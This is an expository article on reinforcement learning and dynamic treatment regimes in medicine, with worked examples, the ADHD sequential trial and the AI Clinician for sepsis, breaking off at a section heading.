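# Safety and Reliability of Reinforcement Learning for Treatment Decisions That Change over Time

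## How a treatment plan is modelled as a sequence of decisions

Treating a long or serious illness usually takes several decisions. A doctor starts a drug, sees how the patient responds, and then continues it, changes the dose, adds a second drug or stops. A dynamic treatment regime, a term from statistics, is a sequence of rules for making these decisions. There is one rule per decision point, and each uses the patient's history so far to choose the next treatment. The same sequence of rules is called a policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing successive actions to maximise total reward over time.

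Both fields try to find good rules from data, which come from trials that randomise patients again at later stages and from ordinary hospital records. Learning from a fixed set of past records, without trying any action on a new patient, is called offline reinforcement learning. It suits medicine, where researchers may not experiment freely on patients. But a learned policy can score well on old records and still harm patients, for instance because a drug works differently late in an illness than early, or because doctors chose treatments for reasons they never recorded.

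A real regime can be a very short rule. *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) describes one from Fast Track, a randomised trial of a programme to prevent conduct disorders and drug use in children identified as at risk from their behaviour in kindergarten. At the end of each semester, a family counsellor filled in a six-item questionnaire on parenting and family functioning, and the total score set the number of home visits for the next semester: 16 for a score of 8 or less, 8 for 9 to 16, and 4 for 17 or more. Low scores meant greater need. The team thought that too many visits could make families dependent, stigmatise them and cause them to drop out, so it did not give every family 16. A family that scores 7 and then 12 gets 16 visits and then 8, while another family on the same regime may get 4 throughout.

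Fast Track's designers had very little guidance on where to set the cut-offs. Murphy set out to provide some by estimating from data the rules that give the best average outcome.

### The model in symbols

Suppose a course of treatment has $T$ decision points. Each one is a stage, and $T$ is the horizon. At stage $t$ the patient is in some state $s_t$ (a summary of their condition), the clinician takes an action $a_t$, and the patient moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P_t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The action brings a reward $r_t(s_t, a_t)$, and the state at the very end brings a last reward $g(s_{T+1})$, say 1 for recovery and 0 for death. A policy is a list of rules $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T)$ with $a_t = \pi_t(s_t)$, and its value is the average total reward it earns:

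$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(s_t, a_t) + g(s_{T+1})\Big].$$

This is a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the patient got there. The subscript on $P_t$ and $r_t$ allows the same drug in the same state to have one effect at stage 1 and another at stage 5. Such a model is called time-inhomogeneous, or "nonstationary" in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026). Without the subscript, the model is time-homogeneous, with one transition table for all stages. This simpler form is the textbook default, and *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) uses it as the foundation for its survey of medical applications.

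Given the transition probabilities and rewards, backward induction finds the best policy. It starts from the end, where $V_{T+1}(s) = g(s)$, and then works through $t = T, T-1, \dots, 1$:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V_t(s) = \max_a Q_t(s,a), \qquad \pi^*_t(s) = \arg\max_a Q_t(s,a).$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of giving treatment $a$ now and choosing as well as possible afterwards.

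We can show that this gives the optimum by working backwards from the last stage. By then the earlier rewards are fixed and what happens next depends only on $s_T$ and $a_T$, so the best action in each state is the one with the largest $Q_T$, whatever the earlier plan was. Now suppose that $V_{t+1}(s')$ is the largest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from stage $t+1$ onwards. A policy that takes action $a$ at stage $t$ has an expected total reward of $r_t(s,a)$ plus the average of its later rewards, which is at most the average of $V_{t+1}(s')$ over the next state $s'$. So no policy can exceed $\max_a Q_t(s,a)$, and a policy that takes the maximising action at this and every later stage achieves it. The same argument then applies one stage earlier.

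With 10 states, 5 treatments and 10 stages, there are $5^{100}$ different policies, a number with 70 digits, but backward induction can find the best one with about 5,000 multiplications.

Statisticians usually do without the Markov assumption. In Murphy's formulation, and in Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, each rule takes the whole history $h_t = (s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, s_t)$ as its input. The recursion has the same shape, with $h_t$ in place of $s_t$:

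$$Q_t(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(H_{t+1}) \mid H_t = h_t, A_t = a_t\big], \qquad V_t(h_t) = \max_{a_t} Q_t(h_t, a_t),$$

where the reward usually arrives as a single outcome at the end. This version is safer, because a patient who has already failed on a drug may well respond differently from one who has never had it, even if their charts look identical today. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, argue that clinical data often violate the Markov assumption for this kind of reason. But histories multiply. With 10 states and 5 treatments there are 10 possible states at stage 5 and 62.5 million possible histories, and no hospital has the patients to fill them. As Zhou, Li and Zhu (2023), in *Policy Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes on Infinite Time Horizon*, point out, the Markov property is unnecessary when the stages are few. Over long horizons, researchers fall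 back on a compact state and hope that it holds everything relevant.

### Two drugs, two stages

A small example shows why the stage subscript matters. A doctor has two chances to treat an ill patient, each time with either a strong drug or a mild one. Only a patient who is still ill after stage 1 gets a second treatment. At the end, recovery scores 1, continued illness 0.5, and death 0.

| Drug and stage | Recovers | Dies | Still ill |
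|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, stage 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Strong, stage 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mild, either stage | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The calculation starts with stage 2. For a patient who is still ill, the strong drug has a value of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the mild drug has a value of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. The mild drug is therefore the right choice, and being ill at the start of stage 2 has a value of 0.6. At stage 1, the strong drug then has a value of 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.82, and the mild drug has a value of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.66. The best plan is to give the strong drug first, then the mild drug if the patient is still ill.

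Suppose an analyst uses one transition table for both stages, and half of the strong-drug records come from each stage. The strong drug's averages are then 0.45 recovered, 0.2 dead and 0.35 still ill, while the mild drug's figures are unchanged. Backward induction on this pooled table gives the strong drug a stage 2 value of 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is higher than the mild drug's 0.6. At stage 1, the strong drug is worth 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.625 = 0.669 and the mild drug 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.675. The analyst therefore recommends the mild drug at stage 1 and the strong drug at stage 2, and forecasts a value of 0.675.

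| Plan | Forecast from the pooled table | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, then strong | 0.675 | 0.57 |
| Strong, then strong | 0.669 | 0.79 |
| Strong, then mild | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Mild, then mild | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The recommended plan is the worst of the four, with a true value of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.57, and the plan that is really best ties for last in the forecast. The strong drug's good results at stage 1 inflate its estimated value at stage 2, so saving it for stage 2 looks better than it is. The arithmetic is correct, and more data would not help, because the pooled averages would still converge on the wrong numbers.

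An even split of the records is also plausible, since it arises if clinicians start a quarter of their patients on the strong drug and later give it to half of those who are still ill. Other prescribing habits change the pooled recommendation. If less than about 43% of the strong-drug records come from stage 1, the pooled table leads to the mild drug twice (0.66). Between about 43% and 53%, it leads to the mild drug and then the strong one. Above that, it leads to the strong drug twice (0.79). No mix of records produces the best plan, and which inferior plan results depends on how often doctors used the strong drug at each stage, which is unrelated to how well it works.

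### Putting the stage into the state

Splitting the single state "ill" into "ill at stage 1" and "ill at stage 2" fixes this. The strong drug now moves a patient from "ill at stage 1" to recovery with probability 0.7, to death with 0.1, and to "ill at stage 2" with 0.2. From "ill at stage 2", it leads to recovery with probability 0.2, to death with 0.3, and to "ill at the end" with 0.5. The probabilities again fit in one table with no time subscripts, and backward induction on it gives 0.6 for "ill at stage 2" and 0.82 for "ill at stage 1".

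Time can be added to the state for any finite horizon. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (2021) does this to apply a method built for time-homogeneous models to time-inhomogeneous ones. The analyst stores the time $t$ with every recorded transition and treats the pair $(s, t)$ as the state, which then moves to $(s', t+1)$. The full stage number is not always necessary. According to a proposition in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), any extra variable is enough if it captures everything in the dynamics that depends on time, and for a process that runs through repeating phases, the current phase and the time elapsed within it are enough. Treatment given in regular cycles, as in much chemotherapy, is roughly this kind of process.

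Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a learning algorithm does not know how much time remains. In their smallest example, an agent can wait for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and jump. An agent that does not know the remaining time cannot tell the first step from the last, so the best it can do is never jump. Adding the remaining time to the input of a standard algorithm significantly improved performance and stability on 19 simulated control tasks. When future rewards were not discounted, the version without this input often diverged. The researchers remark that control theorists had long known that time matters in such problems, and that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked it.

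A model may leave out the stage because including it leaves less data for each estimate. In the two-drug example, splitting the strong-drug records by stage halves the number available for each estimate, which is tolerable. The problem is much worse in diabetes. One public dataset that Zhou, Li and Zhu describe has glucose readings every five minutes for eight weeks, or about 16,000 time points, from 12 patients. A separate rule for each time point would rest on 12 observations, which is far too few. *Estimating Optimal Infinite Horizon Dynamic Treatment Regimes via pT-Learning* (Zhou, Zhu and Qu, 2021) uses the same data and assumes time-homogeneous transitions, meaning that a patient's prospects in a given state do not depend on the date. This assumption is reasonable if the state includes whatever makes 8 a.m. different from midnight. If it doesn't, the error from the two-drug example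 returns, and nothing in the output reveals it.

### Stage, calendar year and elapsed time

The word "time-varying" hides some quite different problems, and a stage index solves only one of them.

The problem so far is that the drug's effect changes from one stage of treatment to the next. Every new patient starts at stage 1 and moves through the same stages, so data from past patients can help predict how future patients will respond, provided the analyst distinguishes between the stages.

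Drift is change over calendar time in patients, medical practice or the way hospitals record data. A stage 1 patient from 2012 and one from 2024 have the same stage index, but resistance to the strong drug may have spread in between. Suppose the drug's stage 1 recovery rate falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and the patients who no longer recover remain ill. Giving the strong drug and then the mild one is now worth 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62, less than the 0.66 from giving the mild drug twice, so a rule learned on the older records is out of date. Adding the stage to the state helped because stages recur with each patient, but adding the calendar year does not fix drift because the records contain no data from future years. The statistical theory mostly assumes there is no drift. Wang and Tom, for instance, treat all patients as independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that drift violates.

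The time between decisions can also vary. Murphy restricts the theory to decisions at set times, and Wang and Tom assume that all patients share the same decision points, but hospital staff act when a patient's condition calls for it. Suppose two drugs each cure 30% of the remaining patients per day, and doctors reassess patients on the first drug daily and patients on the second every second day. The recovery rate per decision will be 0.3 for the first drug and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for the second. A model that counts decisions but ignores the time between them will prefer the second drug, even though the two are equally good.

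Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedGym* that the usual transition model leaves out elapsed time, so it cannot distinguish an hour of a treatment from a day of it. Their benchmark uses simulated patients fitted to intensive-care records, with a model of the body that runs in continuous time. In one experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they compared policies that act at fixed intervals with policies that also choose how long each treatment lasts. Among policies trained on the whole patient population, free timing lowered the average organ-failure score over 70 held-out patients from 7.96 to 7.45 (lower is better), though scores differed between patients by about 2 points either way. Free timing did not bring a similar gain in safety, measured as the share of time with blood lactate below the danger threshold. That share barely changed for those policies,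 from 89.2% to 89.4%, and fell from 91.5% to 88.4% for policies trained on groups of similar patients. These results come from a simulator, with one training run per policy, so the small differences deserve little weight, but they do suggest that timing is itself a treatment decision.

### What past records must satisfy

The discussion so far has assumed that the transition probabilities are known. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from patient records, which show what happened to patients who received a drug, not necessarily what would happen if a policy prescribed it. The conditions under which such records can be used to estimate the effects of a policy go back to the epidemiologist James Robins.

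*A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (Robins, 1986) addresses a problem in occupational health. Workers who leave a job are no longer exposed to its hazards, and sick workers tend to leave. Leaving is therefore a sign of poor health, possibly caused by past exposure, and it also determines future exposure. Standard analyses could underestimate the harm whether or not they adjusted for leaving. Robins treated the observational study as if it were a randomised trial whose assignments had been erased. Applied to copper smelter workers, this method showed that arsenic exposure increased deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, an effect that standard methods had missed. The same problem arises in medical treatment, where a patient's condition results from earlier drugs and determines which drug is given next.

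Murphy used Robins's conditions and his formula for the average outcome under a regime to search for the best regime. Murphy and Robins later developed closely related methods, and Moodie (2007) showed that Murphy's model is a special case of one that Robins published in 2004. Robins's conditions have changed little since.

**Consistency** means that the recorded outcome of a patient who received a treatment is the outcome that treatment would have produced had a policy assigned it. The condition fails if one label covers two different treatments, such as a drug that some wards infuse slowly and others inject all at once. *Backward Bayesian Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) states the condition so that it also requires interventions to be well defined and one patient's treatment not to affect another's outcome. Vaccination against an infectious disease is the standard example of a treatment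 that violates this last requirement.

**No unmeasured confounding** means that at each stage, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under each treatment. This assumption fails when something unrecorded influences both the choice and the outcome. Suppose half of the stage 2 patients in the example are frail, but their records don't show it. The strong drug has a value of 0.6 for sturdy patients and 0.3 for frail ones, while the mild drug has values of 0.75 and 0.45, so the mild drug is better for everybody by 0.15. But doctors can see frailty, and they give the strong drug to 80% of the sturdy patients and 20% of the frail ones. In the records, the strong drug then averages 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 and the mild drug averages 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.51, which makes the worse drug look better.

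Randomising treatment at every stage guarantees the condition of no hidden confounding, which is the main attraction of multi-stage trials. With hospital records, whether the condition holds is a judgement about how doctors decide, and the records cannot confirm it. Compressing the history into a state makes the condition harder to meet. Murphy requires it to hold given everything recorded so far, whereas Zhou, Li and Zhu's version for MDPs requires it to hold given the current state alone. If doctors avoid a drug because of a reaction last week and the state omits that reaction, it becomes a hidden confounder even though it is in the patient's file.

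The **support** condition requires the records to contain the treatments that the policy would give, in the situations where it would give them. It concerns the probabilities of the behaviour policy, which is how treatments were actually chosen in the data. Wang and Tom require every admissible treatment to have a nonzero probability after every history, and *Backward Bayesian Outcome Weighted Learning* requires that probability to be at least some fixed positive number. Murphy requires only that the regime under study could occur in the data, and searches for the best regime among those that meet this condition.

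Even the weaker version is restrictive. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, note that the full condition easily fails in observational data because some treatments are ruled out in some situations, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to clinical guidelines and physicians' preferences. Good medical practice causes the gap, since the data can't show that a dose is dangerous if doctors never give it.

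According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the other conditions give the recorded patterns a causal meaning, and support determines which regimes those patterns can identify. If no doctor in the two-drug example had ever started a patient on the strong drug, the records could not show that the strong drug followed by the mild one is worth 0.82. The best plan they could establish would be the mild drug twice, worth 0.66. An algorithm still needs a value for the missing entry, and if its model extrapolates a high one, backward induction will carry that value to the first stage and recommend the plan because of it. The method in *POLAR* subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward wherever the data are thin. This steers the policy back towards treatments that doctors have tried, but in this example it would also make the method less likely to find the plan worth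 0.82. The same gaps in the records also affect estimates of a finished policy's value.

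## Learning stage by stage from randomised trials

Researchers can avoid both hidden confounding and gaps in support by assigning treatments at random at each decision. This design is called a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART. Doctors disagree about whether to start treating attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with a stimulant drug or with behavioural therapy, and about what to do when the first choice is not enough. *Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD* (Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues, 2016) reports a SMART that studied these questions.

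### The ADHD trial

The team enrolled 152 children aged 5 to 12, treated them for one school year and analysed the 146 who finished. They first randomly assigned about half of the children to a low dose of the stimulant methylphenidate. The others began with light behavioural therapy, in which parents attended eight group training sessions and teachers sent home a daily report card that parents backed with rewards.

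After eight weeks, and then monthly, parents and teachers rated whether the child needed more treatment. A child counted as a non-responder only if two clinicians, who did not know the child's first treatment, agreed that they did. For treatment at school, the team also checked whether the child was consistently meeting fewer than 75% of their behaviour goals. The team then randomised non-responders again, either intensifying their current treatment or adding the other one. Responders stayed on their first treatment and were randomised again only if they got worse.

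The design contains four treatment plans. "Behaviour, then medication" means starting with behavioural therapy and adding the drug only if the child does not respond, so a child who does well on therapy alone follows this plan without taking the drug. That child also follows "behaviour, then more behaviour", so the analysis counted such children towards both plans. It gave responders a weight of 2 and non-responders a weight of 4, because a responder had a 1 in 2 chance of receiving treatment that fits a given plan, while a non-responder, who was randomised twice, had a 1 in 4 chance.

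| Plan | Classroom rule violations per hour | Disciplinary events outside class, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, then more behaviour | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Behaviour, then medication | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Medication, then more medication | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| Medication, then behaviour | 14.3 | 5.5 |

Children who started with behavioural therapy broke classroom rules 8.4 times an hour at the end of the year, compared with 12.6 times for those who started with medication. But medication had looked better early on, and at school 53% of the children who started on it never needed anything more, compared with 33% of those who started with therapy. A researcher who judged the first treatments by early response would have picked medication, the one with more rule-breaking at the end of the year.

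Pelham and colleagues link the reversal to parents' attendance. When parent training came first, 69% of parents attended an adequate number of sessions, compared with only 11% when it came after medication, where 60% attended none. Perhaps parents who had started with medication were reluctant to take on a treatment that required more work from them. The same treatment had a different effect at stage 2 than at stage 1, as in the two-drug example.

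Which plan is best depends on the outcome measured. Pelham and colleagues favour behavioural therapy followed by medication, which did best on most measures. But on the trial's primary outcome, rule violations, the plan with more behavioural therapy did better, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Ratings of ADHD symptoms did not differ significantly in any comparison. A later review, *Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, adds that the plans starting with behavioural therapy cost less to run.

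### What the second randomisation adds

If the team had randomised only the first treatment, doctors and parents would have chosen the second, and their reasons could have distorted the comparison. A second randomisation prevents this because it does not depend on the child's condition, recorded or not. In the earlier frailty example, each drug would get a similar mix of frail and sturdy patients, so the average outcomes would reflect the true difference between the drugs.

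Randomisation also ensures support, meaning that the data contain both options after both first treatments. Every non-responder had an even chance of either option, so the analyst knows the probabilities without estimating them. These advantages apply only to the choices that the team randomised. Responders stayed on their treatment, so the trial cannot show whether a child who does well on the drug could stop taking it.

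Families could also refuse the treatment they were randomly assigned. Thirteen parents, 21% of those offered medication after behavioural therapy, declined it. The results therefore describe the effect of offering each plan. This is usually what a clinic needs to know, but the effect may differ in clinics where families are more or less willing to accept the treatment offered.

Sample size is a more serious limit. The team chose a sample of about 150 children to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the two first treatments. The response rates at school imply about 24 children in each second-stage group after behavioural therapy and about 17 after medication. Groups this small make it hard to compare two treatments, and even harder to learn which kind of child should get which.

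### Regression from the last stage to the first

Backward induction needs to know the effect of each treatment, and a trial supplies only outcomes. Q-learning estimates the missing values by regression, again starting from the last stage. With two options at stage 2, coded $a_2 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1$, Wang and Tom write the model in two parts:

$$Q_2(h_2, a_2) = m_2(h_2) + a_2\, C_2(h_2).$$

Here $m_2$ is the expected outcome under option 0 for a patient with history $h_2$, and the contrast $C_2$ is how much better or worse option 1 would be. The analyst fits both parts to the recorded outcomes, for example by linear regression. For each patient who reached stage 2, the fitted model gives a predicted best outcome,

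$$\tilde{Y} = \hat{m}_2(h_2) + \max\{0, \hat{C}_2(h_2)\}.$$

The analyst then regresses $\tilde{Y}$ on the first treatment and what was known at the start, and picks the first treatment with the higher prediction. For patients who never faced a second decision, $\tilde{Y}$ is their actual outcome. With more stages, the analyst repeats this step back to stage 1, adding any reward earned along the way to the predicted value.

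The averages from the ADHD trial show how this works, using the minimum instead of the maximum because fewer rule violations are better. Among non-responders to behavioural therapy, more therapy led to 6.6 violations an hour and adding medication led to 9.4. Every non-responder in this group therefore gets a predicted best outcome of 6.6, including those who received medication. Non-responders to medication get 14.5, the average for a higher dose, because adding therapy led to 17.1. These predictions replace the actual outcomes so that a child's assignment to the worse second treatment does not count against the first. Averaging over responders and non-responders gives about 7.2 for starting with therapy and 12.7 for starting with medication. The learned regime therefore starts with behavioural therapy and intensifies it for non-responders.

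A regression that included age or defiant behaviour could produce a finer rule, but the model could also be wrong, and randomisation does not protect against that. Zhou and colleagues point out that such errors accumulate backwards through the stages. If the fitted $Q_t$ is off by at most $\eta_t$ at each stage, given the targets it was fitted to, the estimated value at stage 1 can be off by as much as $\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_T$, because taking a maximum does not shrink an error that all the options share.

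Suppose that patients at stage 2 are mildly, moderately or severely ill in equal numbers. The old drug scores 0.5 for all of them. The new drug scores 0.8 for moderate illness and 0.35 for the other two groups, so its average is also 0.5. If the analyst models the difference between the drugs as linear in severity, the fitted line is flat at zero. The analyst concludes that the drugs are equivalent and values reaching stage 2 at 0.5, although correct prescribing would raise that value to 0.6. Suppose also that one first treatment always leads to stage 2 and another ends the illness with a score of 0.55. The analyst recommends the second, although the first is better when good prescribing follows it. With a larger trial, the analyst would make the same mistake with more confidence.

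One alternative is A-learning, which models only the contrast between treatments. Zhou and colleagues describe it as more robust because it does not need to model the whole Q-function. It would not help here, because the modelled contrast has the wrong shape. Flexible models such as random forests could find the hump in the middle, but they need more patients than most trials have.

### Near-ties and confidence intervals

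The maximum in $\tilde{Y}$ causes another problem, upward bias, even if the model is right. Suppose two second-stage drugs each cure exactly half of patients, and the trial gives each drug to 25 patients. Each estimated cure rate has a standard error of 0.1. The larger of the two estimates averages about 0.556 rather than 0.5, because the maximum picks whichever drug did better by chance.

A bias of 0.056 is smaller than the standard error of 0.1, but it matters more at stage 1, which averages over many kinds of patient. With ten kinds of patient and 25 patients per drug in each, the random errors largely cancel in the average, but the bias remains because it is upward for every kind. An analyst who treats each winning drug as if it had been fixed in advance would report a 95% interval of about ±0.062 around the estimate, which would contain the true value of 0.5 only about 58% of the time.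 Four times as many patients would halve both the bias and the width of the interval, so the coverage would stay at about 58%.

The problem disappears when one drug is clearly better, because taking the maximum then gives the same drug in nearly every sample. It is worst when the drugs are equally or almost equally good, which is common in medicine. It can also distort the choice of first treatment by overstating the benefit of whichever one leaves more patients needing a second.

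When a statistic's uncertainty is hard to calculate directly, analysts usually use the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many resampled versions of the data. The bootstrap is unreliable when treatments are nearly tied, because the resamples are drawn from the original sample and carry over its chance difference between treatments as if it were real. *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Yazzourh and Moodie, 2026) notes that decision rules change abruptly near ties, which may invalidate the standard bootstrap.

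Statisticians have several partial remedies. Hard thresholding sets the estimated contrast to zero when it is small relative to its error, and soft thresholding shrinks it towards zero. Both methods remove most of the bias at an exact tie, but they also erase small real differences. *Inference on Optimal Dynamic Policies via Softmax Approximation* (2023) instead replaces the maximum with a softmax, a smooth weighted average that gives more weight to the treatment that looks better. Two tied treatments get about equal weight, while a clear winner gets nearly all of it.

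Newer methods still face this difficulty. In *Deformed Q-learning for High-Dimensional Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), the proof that the estimated values are approximately normal must separately handle cases where the estimated best treatment differs from the true one. The proof works only if the contribution of these cases shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of patients.

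### Keeping more than one good policy

If the data cannot separate two treatments, a method could report both. Yazzourh and Moodie do this by choosing a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and keeping every treatment $a$ for which

$$\hat{Q}_t(h_t,a) \ge \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_t(h_t,a') - \varepsilon\,\Big|\max_{a'} \hat{Q}_t(h_t,a')\Big|.$$

Applying this at every stage would create a huge tree of policies, so they apply it only once, when carrying the last-stage values back to the stage before. They run one set of regressions assuming the best last treatment, another assuming the next best within the tolerance, and so on. Doctors and patients can then choose among the policies by side effects, cost or preference. This choice would have been of some use in the ADHD trial, where a fifth of the families concerned refused medication.

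In a simulated single-decision problem, most of the patients for whom the estimated rule chose the wrong treatment were in the band of near-ties. Yazzourh and Moodie also tried the method on six months of simulated chemotherapy with monthly doses. They trained it on 500 patients with random doses and tested it on 5,000 others. All the learned policies kept tumour size plus toxicity lower than any constant dose did, and they were almost indistinguishable even at $\varepsilon = 0.9$.

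Yazzourh and Moodie interpret this stability as a sign that many policies are nearly as good as the best one. It may equally result from the test's design, since the tolerance enters at a single step and the simulator tracks only two variables through smooth equations, which they acknowledge as a possible explanation.

Adding a constant to the final reward leaves the best policy unchanged but can change which treatments fall within the tolerance. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, estimated values of 10 and 9 are too far apart, but adding 100 to both brings them within the tolerance. The method also builds the set from estimated values without measuring its uncertainty, so "near-equivalent" does not yet mean that the policies are statistically indistinguishable.

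### The cost of a separate model for each stage

Q-learning as described fits a separate regression at each stage. This avoids the pooling error of the two-drug example but leaves less data for each estimate.

Theorists have worked out the cost for tabular problems, meaning those with finite lists of states and treatments. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, count the episodes, here patients, that an algorithm needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With $S$ states, $A$ treatments and a horizon of $H$ stages, the number in the hardest cases grows at least in proportion to

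$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ with stage-specific transitions,} \qquad \frac{H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ with one shared model.}$$

The proof for stage-specific transitions uses a problem where only one treatment, in one state at one stage, slightly raises the chance of a good outcome. The algorithm has to find the right stage as well as the right treatment, which multiplies the possibilities by roughly the number of stages.

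These bounds apply to algorithms that choose treatments as they learn. Yin, Bai and Wang (2021), in *Near-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Double Variance Reduction*, found the same contrast for algorithms that learn from fixed records. The number of patients needed grows as $H^3/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ with stage-specific transitions and as $H^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ with a shared model, and apart from logarithmic factors no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The quantity $d_m$ is the probability of the rarest combination of state and treatment that occurs at any stage. In the ADHD trial at school, if the state records only the first treatment and the response to it, $d_m$ is about 0.12. If a trial randomised every patient between two treatments at each of ten stages, and the state included all past treatments, $d_m$ would be at most 1 in 1,024.

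Going from 2 stages to 10 thus multiplies the requirement by 125 with separate models and by 25 with a shared one, if nothing else changes. These exponents depend on the scale of the rewards. Both papers allow a reward of up to 1 at every stage, so the total can reach $H$. If each stage's reward is at most $1/H$, so that the total is at most 1, the bound grows in proportion to $H$ with separate models and does not depend on $H$ with a shared one. On either scale, the bound for separate models grows faster by a factor of $H$. These worst-case rates do not give a sample size for any particular trial. If a drug's effect changes gradually, neighbouring stages can share part of a model, and the actual requirement may be lower.

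### Borrowing patients from another population

A hospital with few patients can supplement its records with those of a larger hospital. In ordinary regression, an analyst can pool the two sets and then use the smaller one to correct for the difference between them. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Chai, Chen and Fan, 2025) shows why this fails when treatment has several stages. The predicted best outcome at each stage includes the value of all later stages, which depends on how patients progress in their own population. Pooling therefore adds a bias that the analyst cannot easily check, beyond the difference in immediate rewards.

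Their method changes the outcome assigned to each borrowed patient. It keeps the patient's immediate reward but replaces the value of the next stage with the value estimated for the smaller hospital, multiplied by a weight. The weight is the probability of the patient's next state at the smaller hospital divided by its probability at the larger one.

For example, suppose a treatment improves 40% of patients at the small hospital and 80% at the large one, and that the next stage has a value of 0.9 for improved patients and 0.3 for the rest. The correct average for the small hospital is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, but the large hospital's records give 0.78. Weighting the large hospital's improved patients by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and its other patients by 0.6/0.2 = 3 gives the correct 0.54. Only the difference in immediate rewards then remains, and a second regression on the small hospital's own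 patients corrects it. A better estimate at one stage improves the targets for the stage before.

Chai and colleagues prove error bounds for a version that uses neural networks, and report gains on simulated and real data. The method still needs the weights, and estimating how patients progress at the small hospital is hard because it has few records. To deal with this, they assume that the ratio between the two hospitals' transition probabilities is simpler to learn than the probabilities themselves. That is plausible if the same biology drives the illness in both places, but less so if the hospitals differ in something that changes abruptly, such as which patients they send to intensive care.

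## The AI Clinician for sepsis

Hospital records hold far more patients than any SMART, but doctors chose the treatments in them rather than assigning them at random. The AI Clinician, developed at Imperial College London, is a much-discussed attempt to learn a treatment policy from such records. It recommends doses for patients with sepsis, whose blood pressure can fall so low that their organs fail. Intensive care doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood. Excess fluid builds up in the body and damages the organs, and excess vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when to start, so the records show similar patients on different doses, which helps a learning algorithm.

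### Building the policy

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. The team used 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis. Each record covers up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis and up to 48 hours after it, divided into at most 18 four-hour steps. For each step, the team extracted 48 variables, such as age, earlier illnesses, blood pressure, laboratory results and fluid balance. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values, which are the states of the MDP.

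Each action combines one dose level of each drug. Each drug has five levels, one for no drug and four that split the doses doctors gave into equal-sized groups, so there are 25 possible actions. The top fluid level covers all doses above 530 millilitres in four hours. The only reward comes at the end of the record and is +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. A discount factor of 0.99 makes a reward worth 1% less for each step it lies in the future.

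To estimate the transition probabilities, the team counted how often each dose in each state led to each next state. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, a crude way of ensuring support that limits the policy to doses clinicians gave fairly often. They also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment as futile. Doctors often stop vasopressors shortly before such patients die, and the algorithm would have treated stopping the drugs as an attempt to save them.

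Policy iteration then found the best policy for this model. It starts with a random policy, computes the value of every state under it, switches each state to the dose with the highest value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The team repeated the whole process 500 times, each time clustering a different random 80% of the patients, and kept the policy whose value had the highest lower confidence bound in the remaining 20%. They then tested it on a second database with 79,073 sepsis admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States.

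### What the team claimed in 2018

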